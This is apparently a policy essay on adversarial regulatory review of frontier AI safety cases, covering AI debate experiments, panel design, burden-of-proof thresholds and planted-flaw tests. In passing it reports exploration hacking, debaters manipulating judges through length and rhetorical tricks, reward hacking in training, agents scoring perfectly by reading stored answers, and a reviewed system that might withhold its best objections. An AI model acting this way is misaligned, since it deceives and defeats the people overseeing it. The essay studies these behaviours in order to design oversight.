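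In the second round, the advocate breaks the claim about linking into three: that the released version contains the linking code, that linking is switched on for both free and paid accounts, and that linked accounts share one alert history. The challenger's system gives these claims 98%, 10% and 90%. To justify the 10%, it cites a change-log entry showing that engineers switched linking off for free accounts after too many false alarms. The developer's advocate replies that the entry applied only to a test server.

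The two sides now disagree about one setting. The judge's technical assistant checks the released version's configuration and finds that linking is off for free accounts. The challenger wins the point, and the judge has read one line instead of the monitor's entire source code.

The developer's 95% figure does not cover people who rotate free accounts, so safety is "not proved". The judge still does not know how many of them would succeed, but the two sides can measure this in a joint test.

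The judge also never examined claims that neither system disputed. If alerts pile up at weekends, staff may take two days to suspend an account, but the judge would not have learned this from the exchange.

### What a debate-based safety case still lacks

The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, has sketched how a developer might use debate training as evidence in a safety case. The imagined system helps with AI research inside the company, and the part that runs experiments works in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer would have to defend four claims:

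- training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can
- a system that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers
- its error rate will not rise in use, because training continues
- the remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome

UK AISI does not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Researchers have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. The sketch also depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and on human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough.

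The claim about remaining errors is the hardest to apply to a regulator's decision. The sketch covers only low-stakes work, where a few mistakes do little damage before retraining corrects them. A regulator that wrongly approves a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct the mistake, so a low average error rate over thousands of debates is weak assurance about a single release.

### How well people judge AI debates

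*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early debate experiments. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters could help such judges. Kenton (2024) found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate gave no consistent gain over letting the judge answer directly.

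Newer studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning AI systems that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

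The consultancy sessions show the risk of one-sided advocacy. When people began with the right answer and the AI consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. The consultant was GPT-4o, which is much weaker than today's models.

Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. They divided 507 participants among five conditions, with roughly a hundred in each, and balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy.

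People who had just read a debate between two capable AI systems did only a little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. They did worse than Rahman's participants even though the debaters were stronger. This may be because the topics were harder, or because the debaters wrote only 100 words per turn and the judges could not question them.

Judges can also be swayed by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote AI debates about four detective stories, with one side using extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or repeated early "anchors". Among 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausibly anywhere from about 3 to 14), whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which a trick had moved at least one AI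 judge, so an ordinary advocate might gain less, although an advocate that tests its filings on simulated judges would make the same kind of selection.

Only 30% of the participants identified which side was using a trick, and those who did were less likely to side with it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a reason to make advocates point to records that the judge can inspect, although it does not prove that attention to evidence made the judges more accurate.

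Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each story, so the difference may come from the four stories rather than the order. If the order did cause it, that would be worrying for contested review, where the developer always files first.

### What makes a critic useful

Other recent experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge, which lets researchers run thousands of debates and check each verdict against an answer key.

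In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic tell a judge whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solution. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

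The other two pairings showed no gain. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A human judge who is short of time could easily skip the checking too, so human judges need staff who can rerun a test.

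Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals changed almost nothing. A regulator should still include the developer's reply because a developer, unlike someone who has solved a puzzle, has private evidence to produce later. For example, METR dropped several objections after Anthropic supplied more information.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the effects of rewarding models for winning during training. They trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

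But the critic had to keep its messages short. In early runs without word limits, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every dispute by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also removed some useful detail. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them. A regulator should assume that an advocate trained to win will try to win even when it is wrong.

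### From quiz questions to safety cases

In most of these experiments, the judge chose between two options, and the researchers knew which was right. A safety case has no known right answer to check the judgment against, and "safe enough" is a matter of degree. The participants were members of the public who spent perhaps 10 or 15 minutes on a question, while a regulator's judge would have expert staff and several weeks.

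The debate experiments with hidden texts resemble a review in which both sides can read the developer's confidential records but the judge has time for only a few pages. Those debaters had equal access, which a challenger will have only if the law provides it.

A quiz question also defines what the debaters argue about, but in the pathogen example the challenger first had to realise that attackers might rotate accounts. Elasky's programming tasks are closer to that example, because the critic has to find the flaw itself. Even there, the task description specifies what the program must do, whereas nobody can list everything a frontier system might do.

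The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that AI debate can help with narrow questions, such as whether a monitor links free accounts, but poor evidence that it could settle whether to release a system.

### Machines that look for defeaters

A few researchers have tested AI on safety cases directly, though with older models. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses 171 defeaters that an AI model wrote for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

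One of the better defeaters was that the collider's case relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam, and assumed that this system would always warn in time. A weaker one was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system, with no mention of which claim this would undermine.

Two safety experts scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. On why it mattered, they rated 27% to 33% of the defeaters in each case as generic or missing a reason, but they often disagreed about which ones. For the cruise control, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), about what chance would produce. They agreed somewhat more on the other questions, but never strongly.

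Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training software to grade defeaters, using those the experts agreed on. The software reproduces the shared judgments fairly well, but it can't be used to tell who was right when the experts disagreed. A challenger's team should have two people sort AI-generated defeaters separately and keep any that either of them can defend.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI models as reviewers of safety cases and similar documents from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most did fairly well and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes made things up or wrote comments too generic to be useful. The paper concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Current models are much stronger and should do better, though a regulator would need to test that.

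Ratings of the flaws a model found don't measure how many it missed, and figures for missed flaws in safety cases are hard to find. Elasky's experiments offer a rough substitute. The critics in them judged 76–91% of solutions correctly, and most of their mistakes were approving wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws. An AI reviewer that raises no objection to part of a safety case therefore provides little reassurance. A regulator could measure how many flaws an AI system misses by testing it on the invented safety case, with twelve planted flaws, that the regulator uses to choose between challengers.

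A checklist may reduce the number of flaws an AI assistant misses. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, invalid evidence and changes in operating conditions. For example, the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for a flight fails if the battery monitor is badly calibrated. An AI assistant could check every step of a safety case for each kind of defeater. But the list comes from only six safety arguments, mostly about physical machines, so it will not cover every way that a frontier AI system can fail.

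### Whose model may argue

On this evidence, a challenger should be free to use AI as a research assistant, and both sides should be able to use AI debate for narrow questions that the judge can check. Giving only one side an AI advocate is riskier. A human challenger could still answer it, unlike in Rahman's consultancy sessions, but might not keep up. If the regulator lets the developer use an AI advocate, it should pay for the challenger to have one too.

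The challenger will want the strongest model available, because a critic that is no better than the judge adds little. That model may be the developer's own, or even the system under review. If that system is hiding bad intentions, it has a reason to leave its best objections out of the risk case. An honest model may still overlook the same flaws as the developer's other models, which may have helped write the safety case. A developer that hosts the model could also learn the challenger's strategy by reading its questions.

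Different models may still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three AI judges and found that the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. The same could happen with AI challengers. If two models each miss a given flaw 30% of the time, the chance that both miss it is 9% when their errors are independent, but 24% when the second model misses 80% of what the first one misses.

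The challenger's main AI system should come from a developer other than the one under review, or be an open-weight model that the regulator runs. The reviewed developer's model can suggest extra objections, but it should run on isolated computers whose logs neither that developer nor its rivals can read. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the human team should still write its sealed threat analysis before consulting any AI system.

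### Budgets, citations and signatures

A developer can have its advocate write 1,000 versions of a reply, try them on simulated judges and file the most persuasive one. A challenger that can produce only ten is at a disadvantage even if it is right. The theorem about prover-estimator debate assumes that the honest side has about as much computing power as its opponent.

Matching the developer's spending could become expensive. The earlier budget allows the challenger $1.5 million for computing in a full contest. If the developer spent $10 million on its arguments and the regulator matched it, a contest would cost $12.5 million instead of $4 million. Capping each side at $1.5 million of computing for drafting and rehearsing arguments would be cheaper. Computing for real safety tests should not count towards the cap, since the regulator wants more of those tests. The developer would keep usage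 records and sign a statement of the total. Limits on the length of filings would also help, given how Kenton's critic behaved without them.

Every factual statement in an AI-written filing should cite a record that both sides can open, or a test that both can rerun. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) describes a small version of this. An AI attacker and an AI defender argue about whether a chatbot's response is safe, and both must base their arguments on passages from a written policy. The system was at best slightly more accurate than the strongest alternatives, so its main attraction for a regulator is that a person can look up each passage. However, it judges single responses, which are much simpler than safety cases.

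Software can check whether a cited record exists and whether a quotation matches it. If either check fails, the hearing officer should strike the statement, even if an AI reviewer found it convincing. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, also recommends that such checks overrule AI reviewers, after running AI systems that revised and graded their own instructions. In one case, AI agents got a perfect score by reading stored answers, but their true success rate was 68%. A person still has to check that a genuine record supports the statement. In the dispute over linked accounts, the change-log entry was real, and the question was whether it applied to the released system.

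People also need to take responsibility for what they file. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT made up. In a contested review, a named member of the team should sign each objection or reply, confirming that they opened the cited records and believe the point is correct. The signer should be responsible even if an AI system wrote the text. Signers should promptly withdraw any point that turns out to be an honest mistake, and should lose the right to file if they repeatedly sign without checking.

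This rule also limits how many objections a team can file. Suppose an AI system produces 400 possible defeaters. At 15 minutes each, sorting them takes 100 hours, or about a day and a half for a team of eight. If 30% are generic, 280 remain, and spending two hours checking the records behind each one would take the team nearly nine days. The timetable allows only eight days for all of the challenger's tests, interviews and list of defeaters. The team would have to pick perhaps the best 40, which it could check in a little over a day.

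## Choosing the judge and the burden of proof

After the hearing, a judge must decide whether the developer may release the system. The judge will usually know less about AI than either side, and the evidence may leave the main question open. A regulator therefore needs a judge who can follow a technical dispute, and a rule for deciding cases the evidence doesn't settle.

### Six possible judges

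| Judge | Can it follow the evidence? | Can it resist rhetoric? | Can anyone hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's head | Mostly through staff | Fairly well, but may face political pressure | Yes, through politicians and courts |
| Administrative judge | Slowly, with expert help | Well | Yes, through written reasons and appeals |
| Mixed technical and legal panel | Well, with the right specialists | Well | Yes, through written reasons and appeals |
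| Scientific board | Well, within its members' fields | Fairly well, but members may favour their own discipline | Only if it writes reasons that a court can review |
| Citizen jury | Poorly on technical points | Poorly on technical points | Hardly, since jurors serve once and go home |
| AI judge | Possibly very well | Uncertain | Only through the people who chose it |

The regulator's head answers to elected politicians, but few heads will have time to read a safety case, so their staff would in effect decide. An administrative judge, who conducts hearings for a government agency, has long practice in noticing when an advocate avoids a question, but that skill is less useful for working out whether two tests are independent. Scientists can work that out, but they may not know when to exclude late evidence.

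A mixed panel combines these skills, and American nuclear regulation already uses one. Bloch's *The EPA and Scientists (1)* describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing panel as including lawyers, scientists and engineers. A legislature that wants such a panel for AI should write it into the statute, because American law normally assigns formal agency hearings to administrative law judges. Frye's *Survey of Non-ALJ Hearing Programs in the Federal Government* examines the programmes that do not use these judges.

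Citizens would bring independence, but in the AI debate experiments, members of the public did only slightly better than guessing on unfamiliar science. In 1981, William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested that courts could use juries of college graduates for complex cases (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). But a degree in an unrelated field, such as history, would be little help in interpreting a developer's monitoring logs. A citizen jury is better suited to saying how much risk the public should accept.

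An AI judge could read the whole record in minutes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive human judges in bail decisions. But a developer with access to the same model could test its filings on the judge before submitting them, which it could not do with a human panel. AI systems can still help the panel by finding records and checking citations.

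A mixed panel is the best choice for most contests. In the pathogen example, the panel might consist of an administrative judge as chair, a second lawyer, a statistician, a microbiologist and a computer-security specialist.

### Kantrowitz's science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a similar form of adversarial review in 1967. He thought the committees advising government on science often included members who had already made up their minds, and the public could not hold them to account. Under his plan, officials would separate the scientific questions in a dispute from the moral and political ones, different people would act as judge and advocate, and the judges would publish their conclusions. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. He wanted the judges to come from neighboring fields so that they could follow the evidence without having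 taken a side.

In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to work out the details. According to Jurs, interested groups would compete to argue each side, as contractors do for government work, and the National Science Foundation would pay for a first trial. The judges would list the statements both sides accepted, give findings on the disputed ones, and say where the evidence allowed no finding. About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. By January 1977, 28 leading scientific organisations had endorsed a test.

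The full test never took place. Jimmy Carter, who had supported the principle as a candidate, became president that month and had other priorities. Minnesota's new governor then suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but a mediator could not get the utilities and their opponents to agree on the procedure, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978. Kantrowitz later blamed politicians and scientists in Washington, who he thought did not want an institution "that might not be easy to control".

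Critics had also attacked the idea itself. Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions to put to the judges is already political. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would probably have firm views on it. Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings were designed to be fair and poorly suited to finding the truth. Others feared that the public would treat the court's provisional findings as final, and that scientists with minority views would lose funding.

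Mazur, a member of the task force, later answered some of these objections using small trials at universities. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes how he refereed a dispute over whether the fields around power lines harm health. The scientists on each side had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Two who suspected a hazard listed their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable, and the two then wrote a much clearer list. Mazur concluded that people can separate scientific questions from policy in practice, even if philosophers doubt it.

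In these trials, existing data could never settle the few disagreements that remained at the end. Mazur therefore concluded that a science court needed no judges, only a referee to help the two sides list what they agreed and disagreed on. That makes sense if the aim is to give advice, but an AI regulator has to allow or stop a release even when the data can't settle a disagreement. Mazur's finding is a good reason to set the burden of proof in advance.

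He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. A developer that is already free to release its system is on the winning side, so a voluntary contest could easily end like the one in Minnesota.

### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration came closer to holding a science court. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) recounts that the agency approved the artificial sweetener aspartame for dry foods in 1974, on a petition from the drug company G. D. Searle. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how amino acids affect the brain, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in return for a Public Board of Inquiry of three scientists from outside the agency. Doubts about Searle's records then delayed the board while auditors spent more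 than two years examining 15 studies. The auditors found the studies authentic.

Olney, Searle and the agency's Bureau of Foods each nominated candidates for the board. The acting commissioner chose two professors from MIT and a pathologist from the University of California, San Diego. The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980 and ruled that October. It agreed with Searle and the Bureau that aspartame would not cause the kinds of brain damage the objectors feared, but agreed with Olney that Searle had not ruled out brain tumours. It withdrew the approval pending more animal tests.

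The tumour dispute depended on how often untreated rats of the same strain develop brain tumours. The board put the rate at about 0.7%, relying mainly on published studies. At that rate, the 356 untreated rats in Searle's two main studies should have had two or three tumours, but they had seven. The board called one study "bizarre" and set it aside because 3.5% of its untreated rats had tumours. In the other study, 3.5% of the treated rats had tumours, which looked alarming compared with the board's estimate of 0.7% for untreated rats.

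In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board on tumours and approved aspartame. He gave more weight to studies with higher background tumour rates, including National Cancer Institute data in which 2.2% of untreated rats from the same supplier (eight of 368) had tumours. Searle's laboratory had also examined seven or eight sections of each brain, so it was likely to find tumours that a quicker search would miss. Hayes therefore compared the treated rats with untreated rats in the same study, and found no convincing sign that aspartame caused tumours. He thought the increase in tumours that the board suspected at higher doses depended largely on one unusual early tumour.

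Hayes gave detailed reasons and may have been right, but his advisers were divided. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, found that three of the five advisers who reviewed the tumour question did not think Searle's studies had conclusively ruled out tumours. According to UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987), the statistician Satya Dubey had called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. Hayes's summary of his decision does not mention this disagreement. GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressured him and concluded that the agency had followed its process. GAO did not assess the science, so its report does not show whether Hayes or the board was right.

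The procedure had faults regardless of which side was right. The board declined to consider how well Searle had conducted its studies, because it thought that was outside its remit. Hayes took account of a new Japanese study that neither the board nor the parties had examined, although he said it only confirmed his view. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) reports that lawyers complained that the board's legal status was unclear and that its decision did not cite the record. Jasanoff calls the board's findings advisory, while ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says they had the same status as an administrative law judge's initial decision. On either account, the commissioner could reverse them.

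The agency used such a board only once more, in 1983, for the contraceptive Depo-Provera. ACUS thought better management could have avoided much of the cost and delay of both hearings. It suggested appointing the chair at the start, providing more administrative support and an experienced manager, and letting the board explain its decision directly to the agency's head. An AI regulator could adopt all of these changes cheaply.

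Jasanoff objects on more basic grounds that adversarial hearings harden disagreements scientists could otherwise negotiate. Her best example is an expert panel on sulphites, food preservatives that had killed some people with severe sensitivities. The panel first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, manufacturers and scientists, it decided labels were not enough and recommended banning sulphites in some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The agency followed this advice and met no serious opposition.

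However, Jasanoff compares only four cases, and a decision that everyone accepts can still be wrong. Contested review also allows negotiation, since the two sides write a joint statement before the hearing and the judge decides only what they still dispute.

### Keeping the judge away from the challenger

Kantrowitz wanted the judges to be different people from the advocates because he thought advocates lose the objectivity needed to decide. Someone who has spent weeks looking for flaws in a safety case will find it hard to rule that the worst one they found isn't serious.

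Keeping the judge independent of the challenger is harder when both work for the state, because they may share a boss and a budget. The judge might trust a familiar colleague more than the developer's engineers, or the challenger might drop an argument that annoyed the judge last time. In the aspartame case, the FDA's Bureau of Foods argued for approval before the board, and the FDA commissioner then agreed with it. Olney had reason to doubt that he and the Bureau had an equal chance, though this doesn't prove bias.

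The judge and challenger should have different superiors and budgets, and should never discuss a case unless the developer is present or can read what they said. The judge should have no say in the challenger's pay, promotion or next assignment. American law bars agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on the decision, but it exempts applications for initial licences. Approval of a new AI system might fall under that exemption, so an AI statute should state that the ban covers such approvals.

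### What the developer has to prove

The developer should bear the burden of proof. It holds the records, can run most tests more cheaply than anyone else, and profits from the release. If the burden lay on the challenger, a developer could improve its chances by skipping tests that might go badly.

American food law puts the burden of proof on a product's sponsor. In *Cyclamate, Commissioner's Decision* (1980), the FDA refused to approve the sweetener cyclamate because its sponsor had not shown it to be safe. The agency did not have to prove that it was harmful. Ten months later, the FDA approved aspartame, another sweetener, under the same law.

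The burden of proof determines who loses if too much doubt remains, but a judge also needs a standard of proof, which sets how much doubt is too much. For food additives, the standard is a "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful. Congress did not require complete certainty because experts had testified that nobody can prove a chemical absolutely harmless. But the phrase leaves a lot of room for judgment. The aspartame board and the commissioner applied the same burden and standard and reached opposite conclusions.

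The challenger should first have to raise a specific objection and support it, as the six conditions for admitting objections require. The developer must then persuade the judge that the system is safe enough despite that objection, but shouldn't have to answer every imaginable doubt.

### When to block a release

A legislature can make the standard more precise by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let D be the loss from blocking a safe system, including the benefits its users forgo. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and let p be the probability that the system poses an unacceptable danger.

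If the judge releases the system, the expected loss is pL. If the judge blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − p)D. Blocking is the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)D

which means that p must be greater than D/(D + L).

Suppose that blocking a safe system costs $1 billion (D) and releasing a dangerous one costs $99 billion (L). L is then 99 times D, so the judge should block the system if there is more than a 1% chance that it is dangerous. The threshold would be 10% if L were nine times D, and 0.1% if L were 999 times D.

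The formula assumes that a block is permanent. A short delay costs less, so it is justified at a lower risk. If three more months of testing would cost $100 million and would certainly reveal any danger, the delay is justified when the risk is above about 0.1%. If the tests would reveal a danger only half the time, the threshold is about 0.2%.

D and L depend on values as well as facts, so the panel shouldn't choose them. An elected legislature should set them before any case begins, perhaps with advice from a citizen jury, and should define what counts as an unacceptable danger. This partly answers Casper, because the political choices would be public and the panel would only have to estimate p. The figures will still be rough. The legislature also has to put a finite, defensible number on the harm of a catastrophe, because if it treated that harm as infinite, the line would fall to zero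 and no system could pass.

The judge also needs a way to handle conflicting estimates, which the 2024 proposal for risk cases did not provide. Suppose the law tolerates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the developer estimates 0.01% and the challenger estimates 1%. If the judge thinks one of them must be right, the judge has to be about 91% confident in the developer's figure for the weighted average to fall to 0.1%. Weighting the two estimates equally would give about 0.5%, which would block the system.

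### What a challenger's silence is worth

The more often a challenger finds flaws that are there, the more weight a judge should give its failure to find serious ones when deciding whether to approve a system.

Suppose 10,000 systems reach this stage, of which 200 (2%) are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. A strong challenger catches 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly objects to 20% of the safe ones, so it raises no objection to 40 dangerous systems and 7,840 safe ones. When the challenger doesn't object, the chance that a system is dangerous is therefore 40 in 7,880, or about 0.5%. This is below the 1% threshold, so the judge can approve the system.

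A weak challenger that raises as many false alarms but catches only 30% of the 200 dangerous systems misses 140 of them. Of the 7,980 systems it does not object to, about 1.75% are therefore dangerous. At that risk, the judge should still block the release, even without an objection.

| Challenger | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems wrongly opposed | Risk after silence | Risk after an objection |
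|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 1.75% | 3% |

With these figures, a challenger must catch at least 60% of dangerous systems for its silence to bring the risk down to 1%. Even a strong challenger's silence may not be enough if the system looked risky to begin with, since it lowers a starting risk of 5% only to about 1.3%.

More than nine in ten of the strong challenger's objections are false alarms, so the judge should not block a system as soon as one arrives. But an objection raises the risk to 7.5%, and the developer's reply has to do more than cast doubt on the objection to bring the risk back below 1%.

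The starting figure of 2% is the weakest part of the calculation, because regulators have very few past cases to base it on. The panel should state the figure it used and check whether a higher one would change the result.

### Reasons, dissent and appeal

The panel should publish written reasons, and the science court's three lists are a good format for them. The first would contain the facts both sides accept. The second would give the panel's finding on each dispute, with a citation to the record. The third would contain the questions the panel cannot answer from the evidence, with the effect of the burden of proof on each. The panel should also give its estimate of p, so that readers can see how close the decision was.

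Members who disagree should publish their reasons and estimates. Suppose the five members put the risk at 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% and 4%. A majority puts it below the 1% line, but the average is about 1.5%. Using the average would take the minority's fears seriously, but it would also let one member block any system by giving an extreme estimate. A simpler rule is to approve a system only if at least four of the five members put the risk below the line. The system in this example would fail by one vote, and the developer could learn from the published reasons what it had to answer to win over either of the two members who put the risk above the line.

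The regulator's head should not be able to reverse the panel just by weighing the same evidence differently, as the FDA commissioner did with aspartame. A head who thinks the panel made a specific error should send the case back with a public explanation. New evidence should also go back to the panel, so that the challenger can test it.

Both sides need a right of appeal. If only the developer could appeal, a panel that wanted to avoid being overturned would have a reason to approve the system. Courts may also be unwilling to help opponents if the statute doesn't clearly give them a right. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspartame Challenge Rejected* reports that a federal appeals court refused to order public hearings on consumer groups' complaints about aspartame.

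The appeal court should check whether the panel followed the procedure, dealt with the main objections and reached a conclusion that the record can support. Jasanoff notes that expert reviewers already ask agencies many of the questions that courts ask and are better placed to judge the answers. She thinks courts should review decisions more closely when an agency and its scientific advisers disagree.

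While a developer appeals against a block, the system should stay unreleased. If the challenger appeals against an approval, the release could wait ten working days while the court decides whether a longer pause is justified.

### When nobody can follow the argument

Some safety cases may eventually contain arguments that no panel member can understand, especially if AI systems wrote them. Courts already face a milder version of this problem when they review expert agencies' work. Caputo points out that a court can still check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. It can also insist on the agency's real reasons rather than a justification that officials thought of afterwards.

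That last check is hard to apply to an AI system, because the system can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo suggests that studying models' inner workings and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually provide more assurance than courts get from human officials. But METR's checklist for Anthropic showed that even a developer can be wrong about whether its training has put pressure on that reasoning.

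The panel can also test an argument it cannot follow. If the argument is a mathematical proof, software can check every step, though people still have to check that the assumptions describe the real system. If the argument is a claim about how a model behaves, the developer can use it to predict the results of tests the challenger has designed but not yet run.

A few correct predictions prove little. If an argument's predictions are right 90% of the time, 20 in a row will still be right about 12% of the time. The panel would need about 300 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Even then, the model might behave differently outside the tests.

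If nobody can still understand an essential step in the argument, the panel should treat that step as "not proved". It can still approve whatever the rest of the argument supports. For example, if the panel understands why the safeguards are adequate for verified researchers but not why they would stop anonymous attackers, it could approve the system for verified researchers only.

A developer could fairly object that this penalises a sound argument for being too difficult. The rule will sometimes keep a safe system off the market, and D represents the resulting loss. If this happens often, the loss may grow, and the legislature can raise D and accept more risk. Caputo suggests that an accountable human may still need to make the final decision on such thresholds, even if AI systems do much of the technical work.

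## Checking that the review finds real flaws

The challenger's win rate is hard to interpret by itself, although it is the easiest figure for a regulator to publish. If judges side with the challenger in three of 20 contests, most of the systems may have been safe, or the challengers may have been weak. Developers may also have fixed their worst problems before filing because they expected a challenge, much as utilities put off price rises in states with a consumer advocate. In that case, a low win rate would be a good sign. To tell these explanations apart, the regulator needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

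### Planting flaws on purpose

The regulator can use practice safety cases with planted flaws, like the one that helped it choose a challenger, but this time it should track each flaw through to the ruling. If the challenger finds 80% of the planted flaws, the hearing officer admits 90% of those, and the judge gives proper weight to 75% of the admitted flaws, only 54% of the planted flaws affect the decision.

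A small test gives only a rough estimate of a team's catch rate. A team that catches eight of ten planted flaws could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. (A team with a true rate of 44% would still catch eight or more about one time in 40.) In the earlier calculation, a challenger had to catch at least 60% of dangerous systems before its failure to find a problem could justify an approval. Eight out of ten doesn't show that a team catches even 60% of planted flaws. Catching 40 out of 50 would narrow the range to about 66% to 90%. Five practice cases with ten flaws each would provide the 50 flaws. If each case took four specialists 25 days, the five would cost $1.25 million, or under 3% of the $48 million annual budget.

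Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, using three papers with nine major errors planted in each. Reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one or none. In a 1998 test described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A funded team with several weeks and access to the developer's records should do better than a journal's reviewers, but a regulator should test this rather than assume it.

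Litvak (2026) ran a similar test on AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important text. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. For example, one paper no longer stated that its authors had disclosed every measure they took.

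This is worrying for contested review, since challengers are appointed in large part to find the hazards that developers leave out. Practice safety cases should therefore contain deletions as well as false statements. In the pathogen example, the regulator could remove the line recording that engineers had switched off account linking for free users.

Catch rates from different tests are hard to compare. *FLAWS* (2025) planted errors that undermined papers' main claims, and the best of five AI models identified only 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. The low rate could be due to harder errors, older models or both. A regulator should give competing teams the same practice cases and keep those cases secret so that they can be reused.

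The check should also count false alarms. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125, but Litvak did not check how many were correct. A challenger could raise its catch rate by objecting to everything, as Stillwater did, so some practice cases should have no planted flaws.

Even a careful test will probably overstate how well the review finds real flaws. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI review system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. The regulator can partly correct for this by testing reviewers on old safety documents whose mistakes were discovered later, with all mention of the discovery removed. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers would make a good test for a team that hadn't heard of it.

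People may also try harder when they know they are taking a test. Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A regulator could similarly plant one or two flaws in a real filing with the developer's help, keep a sealed list of them, and correct the filing before the hearing.

### Estimating what nobody found

Planted flaws measure how well a team finds flaws in general. To estimate how many flaws remain in a particular safety case, the regulator can have two teams examine it separately and compare the flaws they find.

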